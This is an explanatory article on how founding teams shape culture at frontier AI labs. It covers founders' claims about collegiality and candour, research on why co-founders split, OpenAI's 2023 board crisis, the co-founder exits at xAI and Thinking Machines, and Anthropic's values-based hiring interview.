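# How founding teams shape the culture of frontier AI labs: collegiality, candour and internal politics

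## AI labs, their founders and what "culture" means here

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Perhaps a dozen exist, and founders still run most of the well-known ones. Several of these founders say they have built workplaces with little ego, little infighting and a lot of open argument, and that their companies hire better and act more safely as a result. The claim matters to outsiders because a lab's staff are usually the first people able to notice that a model is dangerous or that a test went wrong. Whether they mention it, and whether anyone with authority listens, depends partly on law and company structure and partly on what people loosely call culture.

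### The labs

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) listed Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and seven other engineers and scientists as founding members. Altman is now chief executive. Brockman, now president, took over the ChatGPT business in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an account from The Verge that he was running daily operations by August.

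Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with an in-house research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis runs the combined unit, Google DeepMind, but it is part of a much larger company, so its founders set only some of its rules.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela started Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. The group "really trusted each other and wanted to work together", he said in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He is chief executive, and she runs the company day to day.

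Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews's running page *xAI*. The company merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026) in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, in October, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, but most people still call the company xAI.

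Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and heads it. Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded a quantitative hedge fund, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and leads it. Very little first-hand testimony about working at DeepSeek is available in English.

One of these six companies is OpenAI, and three others have a founder who came from it. So when a founder talks about infighting at other labs, there is a fair chance they are talking about former colleagues.

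### What the founders claim

Anthropic's recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles. The sixth, "Be helpful, honest, and harmless", is also the company's description of what it wants from Claude, its AI model. The text under it says that "Anthropic is a high-trust, low-ego organization" and that staff "communicate kindly and directly, assuming good intentions even in disagreement". Boris Cherny, who heads the coding product Claude Code, said more bluntly that "ego just gets in the way of stuff" in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026).

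Dario Amodei made the case at more length in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, which Fortune (2026) dates to February 2026. He guessed that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture, so that everyone "works together instead of against each other". He said he saw "decoherence and people fighting each other" at some other AI companies, which he declined to name. Much of this was there from the start, he said, and it got worse as the companies grew. He said people at Anthropic "aren't trying to get ahead at each other's expense or backstab each other", though he acknowledged that the record was not perfect.

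This combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people at Anthropic behave this way and people elsewhere often don't. The second is Amodei's view that the culture makes the company a better place to work, makes people "more than the sum of their parts" and raises the odds of accomplishing the mission. Since Anthropic defines its mission as getting the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI, the claim about the mission is also a claim about safety. The first claim could be true even if the culture had none of these effects.

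An engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later makes similar claims about the company in the essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. The engineer calls OpenAI "very meritocratic" and reports that leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out. Many of the best leaders were poor at presenting to the whole company or at political manoeuvring, but this mattered less than it might elsewhere. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. "The best ideas do tend to win," the engineer writes, but adds in a footnote that this may be changing as more senior leaders arrive from outside.

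If OpenAI is one of the companies Amodei had in mind, these two accounts are in tension, though they may describe different levels of the company. A feud between executives may not affect a dozen engineers trying to ship a product, and an executive who has watched such feuds may know little about the engineers.

Murati emphasises structural checks instead. In June 2026, in her first public appearance in eighteen months, she looked back on the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and argued that AI has too few of them, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*. Such checks can work whether or not people like each other. Anthropic has one: stockholders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect its board, according to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*. This makes the claim about effects harder to test,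 because if Anthropic does behave more safely than its rivals, the trust may be part of the reason.

### The terms

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the most widely used account of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). He defined a group's culture as the basic assumptions its members learned while solving shared problems, which worked well enough to be taught to newcomers as the right way to see things. He distinguished three layers. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can observe, such as the office, the chat channels or who talks in meetings. Espoused values are what members say they believe. The deepest layer is the assumptions themselves, which members seldom state because they take them for granted.

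"Low-ego" on a careers page is an espoused value, and such values can drift far from practice. OpenAI's founders, for example, wrote in 2015 that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Ten years later, the departing engineer described "a very secretive place" where staff could not discuss their projects in any detail with outsiders.

Schein also had a theory of how founders pass their own assumptions on to a company, which is the main reason to study founding teams. He thought leaders shape culture most strongly through what they pay attention to, how they react in a crisis, where they put money, and whom they reward, hire, promote and push out. He ranked formal statements of values among the weaker influences. On this theory, seven principles on a lab's website are poor evidence of its culture until someone checks them against its promotions and dismissals.

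A norm is narrower than a culture. It is an unwritten rule that members of a group follow and expect others to follow. For example, an engineer who finds a mistake in a colleague's code might send a private message at one company but post it in the team's channel at another. Newcomers who break such a norm soon learn that others expected them to follow it.

Collegiality means treating colleagues as partners rather than rivals. Candour means saying what one believes about the work, including to people with more power. Labs use "low ego" to describe people who put the work above personal status and credit.

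Internal politics is harder to define. The working definition here is seeking influence, credit or resources for oneself or one's team at the expense of the organisation's goals, but people can disagree about whether an action serves those goals. If the head of a safety team lobbies the chief executive for more computer chips, her team will call this doing her job, while the team that loses the chips may well call it politics. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by measuring perceptions. K. Michele Kacmar and Gerald Ferris published a questionnaire for this in 1991, and Kacmar and Dawn Carlson revised it in 1997. It asks employees about openly self-serving behaviour, about whether pay and promotion follow the stated policies, and about "going along to get ahead", which means keeping quiet or agreeing with the powerful because it is safe. The third part complicates the labs' claim,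 because a workplace where nobody quarrels can still score as highly political if people who disagree are denied promotion.

Voice is an employee's choice to raise a problem or an idea with someone who could act on it; the opposite is silence. The term goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can either leave or complain.

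Whether they complain depends in part on psychological safety. In a 1999 paper on 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined this as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. People on such a team don't expect to be punished for asking a naive question, admitting an error or challenging a plan. Psychological safety belongs to a team, so it can vary widely within one company.

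The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry, where an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency took it up after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It refers to the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. Psychological safety helps people report danger, but it doesn't guarantee that the organisation will act. A team can feel free to raise a fault with a manager who has no procedure for delaying a launch.

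### Friendly, candid and free of politics

Founders tend to run three properties together: collegiality, candour and the absence of politics. Invented cases show how easily they separate.

Suppose eight researchers eat lunch together every day. In the week before a launch, one of them realises that a colleague ran the safety tests on an outdated version of the model. The colleague has a new baby and has been working until midnight, so the researcher decides that the difference is probably small and says nothing. Everyone on the team is kind and nobody is scheming, but the model launches with the mistake uncorrected.

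Candour can be political. Suppose two team leads criticise each other's plans in a channel that four hundred people read, and every criticism is accurate. The lead whose plan wins gets next quarter's chips, so each looks for faults only in the rival's plan and keeps quiet about the faults in their own.

In a third company the founder decides everything personally, from chip budgets to job titles, and no one has ever talked the founder out of a decision. Staff don't jockey for position because there is nothing to gain by it. They don't argue about the decisions either. (If the founder could be swayed, the politics would presumably come back as competition for the founder's ear.)

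Amodei told Patel that in a company of people who trust each other, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered". People do speak more freely when they expect others to take it well, but Edmondson's 1999 paper separated psychological safety from group cohesion because closeness can make people less willing to challenge one another. Amodei was also talking mainly about his own frankness with the staff. He does take their questions and read the results of internal surveys, but his frankness is weak evidence that they are candid with him, because a chief executive risks little by being unfiltered and a junior engineer who tells him that a launch should wait may risk a good deal.

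### Kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about life inside these labs is testimony, and the speaker nearly always has something riding on it.

Founders know what they intended and how they spent their time. They also recruit from the same small pool of researchers as their competitors, so a remark about backstabbing at other labs also promotes their own lab to recruits. Amodei made his remark when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, according to Fortune, which suggests how much was at stake. Even an honest founder will not have heard what staff are afraid to tell them. Founders' admissions therefore deserve more weight than their praise or their claims about rivals. Amodei saw OpenAI from the inside until he left to start Anthropic, so anything he says about quarrels there since then is presumably second-hand.

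Former employees can compare the official story with their own days at work. *Reflections on OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of this, describing itself as "my little window" on a big place and warning that there is no single OpenAI experience. The team that launched Codex numbered about seventeen, in a company of more than 3,000. The essay also says the work might one day draw its author back, and thanks Brockman, by his initials, for the chance to work there. None of this makes the essay false, but its author had something to lose by criticising OpenAI. Other former employees may still hold shares, or may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. People who write publicly about an old employer are also more likely than most to have loved it or hated it.

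Reporters correct for some of this but add biases of their own. Their best material dates from the time of the events. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages that people wrote before they knew how the dispute would end. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* opens with a phone call in August 2026 in which Brockman told the chief revenue officer, eight months into the job, that her time at the company was ending. But somebody chose to leak those Slack messages, and people have little reason to leak records of an uneventful week. Reporters also cover OpenAI heavily and DeepSeek hardly at all, so a lack of stories about infighting at DeepSeek is almost no evidence that there is none. Even a well-documented episode can be interpreted in more than one way. Employees making a president back down might be evidence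 of internal politics, or of staff who speak up and get a hearing.

Data on staff movements, which analysts usually assemble from public career profiles, are harder for a company to spin, but they don't show why people moved. One of xAI's eleven departed co-founders left because of Lyme disease, DoNews reported. The departing OpenAI engineer attributed about 70% of leaders' exits there to growth alone, because the jobs had changed so much in two or three years. People also leave because of pay and the timing of share grants, and a count of departures doesn't separate any of these reasons from discontent.

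Court cases can make private emails public, and witnesses testify under oath. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury trial in 2026. However, lawyers on each side pick the passages that help their client, and the disputes are often years old by the time a court hears them. Court records also over-represent dramatic disputes, because staff who keep their objections to themselves leave no evidence to present at trial.

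Research on other kinds of firm, by contrast, is systematic and done by people with no stake in any AI lab, but it does not study the labs themselves. The closest research is on software teams. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies published since 2006 and found that teams with more psychological safety tended to report higher productivity, better software, more innovation and greater satisfaction. These are associations, and success may just as readily be the cause of a team's feeling of safety. The studies also differ in how they define and measure psychological safety, and Manzoor and colleagues found only limited evidence on which practices strengthen it or how long any gain lasts. Founders who say they built such a culture on purpose are therefore claiming to have done something that researchers do not yet know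 how to do reliably in ordinary software companies.

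## Why some founding teams stay together and others split

Outsiders can seldom tell whether the people running a lab get on, but they can check whether its founders are still there. All seven people whom Anthropic calls its co-founders remain, almost six years after they started the company. At xAI, all eleven of Musk's co-founders left within about three years. This difference may suggest that Anthropic has little internal politics and that xAI had a lot, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often founding teams break up anyway, and why. Researchers have studied both questions at thousands of ordinary start-ups.

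### What makes founders fall out

Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, surveyed American technology and life-sciences start-ups every year from 2000 to 2009, collecting data on about 9,900 founders at 3,607 companies. In his Stanford lecture *The Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman (2012) traced trouble between founders to their earlier relationships, their roles and their rewards. He cited an older survey in which venture capitalists blamed 65% of failures among their high-potential companies on people problems, such as tension between founders. Investors may prefer that explanation to admitting they backed a bad product, so the figure is probably too high.

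More than half of the teams in Wasserman's data were friends or relatives who had not worked together, and these teams lost founders soonest. Former co-workers made the most stable teams, and friends were less stable than even near-strangers. In a companion video, *Founder's Dilemmas: Relationships*, he explains that friends assume they agree and never check, whereas acquaintances know they don't know each other, so they raise awkward subjects early. Friends also have more to lose from a quarrel, so they put it off. OnStartups' *Avoiding Founder Failure 26 Quick Tips and Real Data* puts the effect at a 30% higher likelihood of losing a co-founder for each additional social relationship in the team.

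Founding a company with strangers has risks too. Gustafsson's *Unknown co-founders increase the risk of startup failure* describes a study of more than 3,000 companies that had raised money on Kickstarter, in which bringing in previously unknown co-founders made failure more likely. The earlier result concerns founders leaving and this one concerns companies failing, but both are compatible with the idea that it helps to have seen someone work before founding a company with them.

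In *The influence of founding team company affiliations on firm behavior*, Christine Beckman (2006) argued that founders from the same company have a shared understanding and can act quickly, while founders from many companies bring a wider range of ideas. Her sample was 141 high-technology firms, whose 329 founders had worked for about 1,300 employers, according to a summary by the University of California, Santa Barbara. Teams with a common employer tended to stick to familiar methods and got products to market sooner, but only firms whose founders had both shared and separate backgrounds were more likely to grow.

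Beckman measured strategy and growth, but not conflict. Her results support the idea that founders who shared an employer agree quickly, though this may just mean that nobody looked for an alternative. The advantage of a shared past may also be temporary. *Shared and shared alike?* (2015), a study of banks founded in four American states between 1996 and 2006, found that it wore off as the whole team built up a history together at the new bank.

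The role of CEO causes the most trouble. Half of the founder-CEOs in Wasserman's data had lost the job a little over four years after founding, and in 73% of those cases the board forced them out. Successful founders were more likely to be replaced. The odds rose with each round of investment and when the company finished its product, because a bigger company needs different skills and has more powerful investors.

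Splitting equity equally can cause resentment, even though it seems the arrangement least likely to do so. Robin Chase and her co-founder at Zipcar, the car-sharing company, shook hands on a 50-50 split. Chase then spent a year and a half building the business while her co-founder kept another job, and she later called it the stupidest handshake she had ever made. Wasserman contrasts this with Ockham Technologies, where three former colleagues negotiated a 50-30-20 split and wrote down how it would change if one of them worked part-time or never joined. He thinks the conditions mattered more than the percentages, partly because negotiating those conditions gave the founders practice at disagreeing.

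*The First Deal* (Hellmann and Wasserman, 2011) presents a simple model of how founders choose between splitting equity equally and negotiating. Negotiating takes time and is awkward, which the model treats as a loss of *k* to each founder, while an equal split involves no such loss. Each founder also has a private guess, *δ*, of how far their fair share exceeds an equal one. If the company's expected value is *π*, a founder asks to negotiate whenever *δπ > k*. For example, if a venture is expected to be worth $10 million, a founder who feels entitled to an extra 5% would ask to negotiate if *k* were less than $500,000.

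One such request forces everyone to negotiate, so equal splits should be rarer in larger teams. If each founder had an independent one-in-three chance of asking, two founders would split equally 44% of the time, three founders 30%, and seven about 6%. The real figures for small teams are close to this. Among American start-ups on Carta, which keeps ownership records, 44% of two-founder teams and 27% of three-founder teams split equally (Walker, 2026, *Two-Founder Startups Split Equity More Equally Than Larger Teams*). Larger teams usually gave the chief executive extra.

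Hellmann and Wasserman tested their model on 1,476 founders at 511 ventures. About a third of the teams had split their equity equally, and 47% of all teams had agreed on the division within a day. Investors valued the equal splitters lower at the first funding round, particularly those that had decided quickly. Hellmann and Wasserman suggest that founders who avoid a hard negotiation with each other may also be poor at negotiating with investors. They do not think the equal split itself lowered the valuations.

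### Leaving OpenAI for Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had all worked together at OpenAI, which makes them the most stable type of team in Wasserman's data. They also included a brother and sister, Dario and Daniela Amodei. On his figures, that family tie should make the team less stable, although the two had also been colleagues.

Accounts of why the group left OpenAI overlap but differ. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that its members believed more strongly than most people there that adding computing power would keep making models better, and that this alone would not give the models good values. He did not mention a quarrel. Several former employees gave Nolan a harsher account in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). They said the group thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal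 conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman had played a part.

The two motives are hard to separate, because a colleague's honesty becomes a safety question for someone who believes that a technology could kill a great many people. There was also a contest over authority. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the dispute, testified in 2025 that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and to have Greg Brockman fired. Amodei's supporters could call that an attempt to put safety-minded people in charge, and Brockman's could call it a power struggle. Everyone in this dispute now has a stake in a competing company or in the history of one, and the former employees were recalling events from about six years earlier.

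Amodei has said that the founders divided Anthropic fairly evenly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported, and the company's stock-market filing of October 2026 supports this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each of the seven held between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. The chief executive held the sixth-largest stake, but he would rank first if the shares he has moved into charitable funds were included.

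An equal split among seven founders is very unusual. It is better evidence of low ego than anything on a careers page, because Amodei could probably have had a larger share. But it doesn't establish how the founders treated each other. In Hellmann and Wasserman's model, an equal split can mean that nobody wanted an awkward conversation. They also found that teams that split equity equally tended to pay founders equal salaries, which suggests that some teams value equality. Anthropic's founders may have valued it too. They had also seen each other's work at OpenAI, so they were less likely than Chase to be surprised by how much each person did.

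The count of seven excludes Ben Mann, who came from OpenAI with the group and has been at Anthropic since it began. A footnote in the filing describes him only as "often referred to as a co-founder". Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that he will have no say over the founders' controlling share. His stake is not public. Anthropic had called him a co-founder twelve days before the filing, although Amodei was already counting seven in 2024. Mann still helps to lead the company's experimental products, and a spokesperson said his role had not changed. Nothing public points to a dispute. Whether there are seven founders or eight, none has left, but the near-equality applies only to the seven.

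### OpenAI's founders and November 2023

OpenAI's founders were arguing over roles less than two years after they started. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing adding a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to say they feared Musk's proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the technology. They also told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk's lawsuit later made the email public. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI says he had wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive, while Musk says the others betrayed a charity he had paid for. By the end of 2024, only three of the eleven people named in the founding announcement still worked there: Altman, Brockman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba.

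The best-known crisis began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its statement, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered its work, but it gave no example. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive. On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or safety practices.

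Talks about bringing Altman back failed on Sunday. The board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday employees began signing a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it. So did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

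Dismissing a founder-CEO was ordinary by Wasserman's figures, but it was highly unusual for the staff to reverse the decision in five days. Loyalty surely explains some of the support for their letter. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Each new signature also made it more awkward to be one of the few who hadn't signed. The board had given employees no facts that might have persuaded them.

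Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In reply, OpenAI relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had overseen and summarised that March. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Altman conceded at the time that he should have handled a conflict with a former director with more grace, and in January 2025 he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

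Sutskever gave the most detailed account of politics among the executives when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". As one example, he testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

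Sutskever's account calls for caution. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, he admitted that much of what he had thought he knew was second-hand, and by the time he testified he was running a rival company. His own methods were also political by most definitions. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman, and sent the memo by disappearing email. He explained that Altman would have made the discussions go away if he had found out about them. Whether or not that fear was justified, a co-founder with a seat on the board did not think it safe to criticise the chief executive openly.

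The departing engineer who found OpenAI so meritocratic joined six months after the crisis and worked on a product, well away from these executives.

### xAI, Thinking Machines and the smaller splits

Musk recruited his eleven xAI co-founders from several companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Beckman's findings suggest that such a team would search widely and agree slowly. Christian Szegedy and Kyle Kosic were among the first to leave, and Igor Babuschkin followed in August 2025, according to The Decoder (2026). Most of the others left within about ten weeks in early 2026, around the time of the merger with SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that nine had left by March 16. Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were the last two, and Nordeen left on March 27, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

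Musk first presented the co-founders' exits from xAI as part of a reorganisation "to improve speed of execution", according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. A month later, in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He did not say who was at fault.

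The people who left mostly said nice things. Jimmy Ba, for example, sent Musk "enormous thanks". Farewell posts are poor evidence either way, because few people would publicly insult someone who may still control the value of their shares. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Greg Yang, the co-founder with Lyme disease, said he had noticed symptoms only after pushing himself "hard building xAI". His exit was at least partly connected with how the company worked, though it was not the result of a quarrel.

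Thinking Machines Lab fits less well with the theory that former colleagues stay together, since most of its founders had worked with Murati at OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI the following January. By August 2026, Lilian Weng had also left, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year. She said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a narrower job. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Their time at OpenAI had given these co-founders a former employer to return to as well as experience working together.

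Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025. At DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman gave up most of his management duties in 2019 after complaints about how he treated staff, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, and he later apologised. He moved to Google, then left in 2022 to start another company. Liang Wenfeng, who leads DeepSeek, has no well-known co-founders, so the lack of a founders' split there means little.

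### Does staying together show that there is little politics?

*Three Common Myths About Founders in VC-Backed Startups* (Walker, 2025) reports that about 25% of venture-backed companies lose a co-founder in their first four years. If those companies typically have two or three founders, each founder has roughly a 9% to 13% chance of leaving in that time. If seven founders each had those odds and decided independently, the chance that all of them would still be there after four years would be roughly 37% to 51%.

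Anthropic's seven have lasted longer than that, which lowers the odds, but not by much if they resemble the founders in Walker (2025), in *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding*, whose exits were concentrated in the first three years. Founders also tend to leave in clusters, and this raises the chance that nobody goes. So a team that stays as united as Anthropic's is somewhat unusual, but ordinary luck would produce one fairly often. The same odds would have cost xAI one or perhaps two of its eleven. Luck doesn't explain xAI, and its departures are therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than Anthropic's lack of departures is of harmony. (Part of the gap may come from the word itself. "Co-founder" is a title that companies hand out, and some of xAI's eleven may have been closer to senior early hires.)

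Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. At the last private share price, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had a stake worth about $14 billion, and a founder leaving shortly before a stock-market listing might have frightened investors. But people who leave generally keep the shares they have already earned, so a rising price gives them less reason to stay than it seems to. At xAI it may have encouraged co-founders to leave. SpaceX bought the company at a valuation of $250 billion in February 2026, and most of the remaining co-founders had left by the end of March. Anthropic's seven also have control to consider, because the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives their joint holding company 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

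Commercial success is a weaker explanation for why founding teams stay together. People quarrel less about blame when a company is doing well, as Anthropic has been. But OpenAI was also doing well in November 2023, a year after it launched ChatGPT, when its founders fell out over who could be trusted to run it. Wasserman's finding that successful founders lose the top job sooner also suggests that success doesn't keep teams together.

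Selection at the start probably explains more. Anthropic's founders already agreed about scaling and safety, the two questions most likely to divide an AI lab, and had parted from colleagues who disagreed. Nolan reports that most of the early employees also came from the AI safety community. A team like this may get along because it has little to argue about. If so, their getting along isn't evidence that the company handles disagreement well, and a lab whose founders hold different views could not get the same result by copying Anthropic's norms.

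Gabriel Petersson, who works at OpenAI, instead argues that circumstances are to blame, and that strategic pivots and hiring people with the temperament of founders make conflict likely. This is plausible, because a pivot changes whose work matters most, and people who are used to running things don't readily accept someone else's decision. OpenAI changed from a non-profit research group into a consumer product company, and in Beckman's sample large founding teams were 60% more likely than others to change the company's basic concept. The argument is also convenient for an OpenAI employee, because it makes conflict a by-product of ambition. It would not explain a chief executive telling two people different things, as Sutskever alleged. Anthropic also changed greatly, from a research group to a company with more than 5,000 employees and a huge business, but kept its founders.

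Founders can also stay together in a company full of politics. Altman and Brockman have worked together at OpenAI since 2015, and they stayed through the industry's best-documented feud because they won it. The number of founders who remain is an even poorer guide to relations lower in the company, such as those between a research team and a product team that want the same chips.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so its founders will be able to sell their stakes more easily. If all seven are still at the company in a few years, money will be a less convincing explanation for why they stayed.

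## Hiring, job titles and pay as ways to keep egos and rivalry down

Anthropic's founders chose one another after working together for years. A company with thousands of employees can't hire that way, so its leaders need other ways to screen out people who would compete for status and to give the people they hire less to compete for. Anthropic relies on an interview about values, job titles that reveal little about rank, and a policy of not negotiating pay. Other labs use some of the same methods, but Anthropic's leaders talk about theirs far more, so most of the evidence is about Anthropic.

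### The culture interview

"Anthropic's had a culture interview since day one," Daniela Amodei said in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024). She had previously led recruiting at OpenAI and at Stripe, a payments company. She advised other founders to write down their values, with examples that show employees what to do differently, and to assess candidates against those values as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warned, interviewing becomes "a lot of vibes" and companies hire people who are "sort of like me".

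Every candidate takes this interview, whatever the job. The interviewers are employees nominated for the task, who work from suggested questions rather than a full script, according to Axios' *Scoop*, an August 2026 report on Anthropic's hiring. Meyer, in *Mission as Management*, adds that they must have completed several stages of training and spent at least 30 days at the company. They can come from any department, and a candidate who passed every technical round can still be rejected because of a low score from one of them, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026).

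Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, tells its customers to expect several minutes of follow-up questions on a single topic, often about decisions they would now make differently. Some candidates told Bloomberg that the experience felt more like therapy than an interview.

Anthropic's best-known interview question is about money. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock became worthless. Others remembered a milder version, about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question was not asked in their time, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, mention it as early as 2025. One poster wrote that they had honestly said they would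 be unhappy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

Boris Cherny looks for generalists who understand design or data as well as engineering, for people with low ego, and for "empiricists", who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong. He wants people to feel safe shipping an idea that may turn out badly. The preference for low ego is common, and Burleigh found executives at Chanel, the software company Twilio and a probiotic soda brand who also avoid big egos. Anthropic is more unusual in holding a separate interview on values that can overrule the technical ones. Shortly before the company's stock-market listing, Amodei said that it had turned away even highly skilled people who were the wrong type, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic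 CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses to* (2026). Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish article on the same remarks, reports that he prefers people who work well in teams and care about the public good.

### How coaching weakens the interview

The effect of an interview like this depends on who applies and how many of the wrong people get through. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, 40 are mission-driven, meaning they would still want the job if the shares were worthless. If the interview passes 90% of them and 30% of the rest, 36 mission-driven candidates and 18 others get through. The mission-driven share rises from 40% of applicants to 67% of those who pass.

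Now suppose the others hire coaches and learn what interviewers like to hear, so that 70% of them pass. The same 36 mission-driven candidates get through, but so do 42 others, and the mission-driven share falls to 46%. After 100 careful interviews, the company has a group only slightly more committed than one chosen at random. Even if coaching also helped every sincere candidate pass, the share would rise only to 49%.

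The mix of applicants matters as much, and it probably changes as a company gets rich. The table also includes a case where only 20% of applicants are mission-driven.

| Applicants who are mission-driven | Other applicants who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% | 43% |
| 20% | 70% | 24% |

Bloomberg reported in mid-2026 that applicants to Anthropic were spending an average of $4,600 on private preparation, although nobody has measured how this coaching affects pass rates. Some of the money pays for mock technical interviews, which don't affect how well a company can judge applicants' motives. But Exponent publishes a guide to the culture interview that describes strong candidates as owning their mistakes, speaking candidly about difficult subjects and habitually considering risks, and anyone can prepare stories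 that fit this description.

The financial motive has also grown. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price in November 2026. New recruits won't get shares as cheaply, but the figure must attract some people who care little about the mission.

The stock question does little to screen out such people, because anyone can say they would accept a loss. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates two groups of applicants only if it is harder to send for the group that lacks the desired quality. Giving up real shares is a better signal, but no employer can ask for that at an interview. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety two months before any of his equity vested, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

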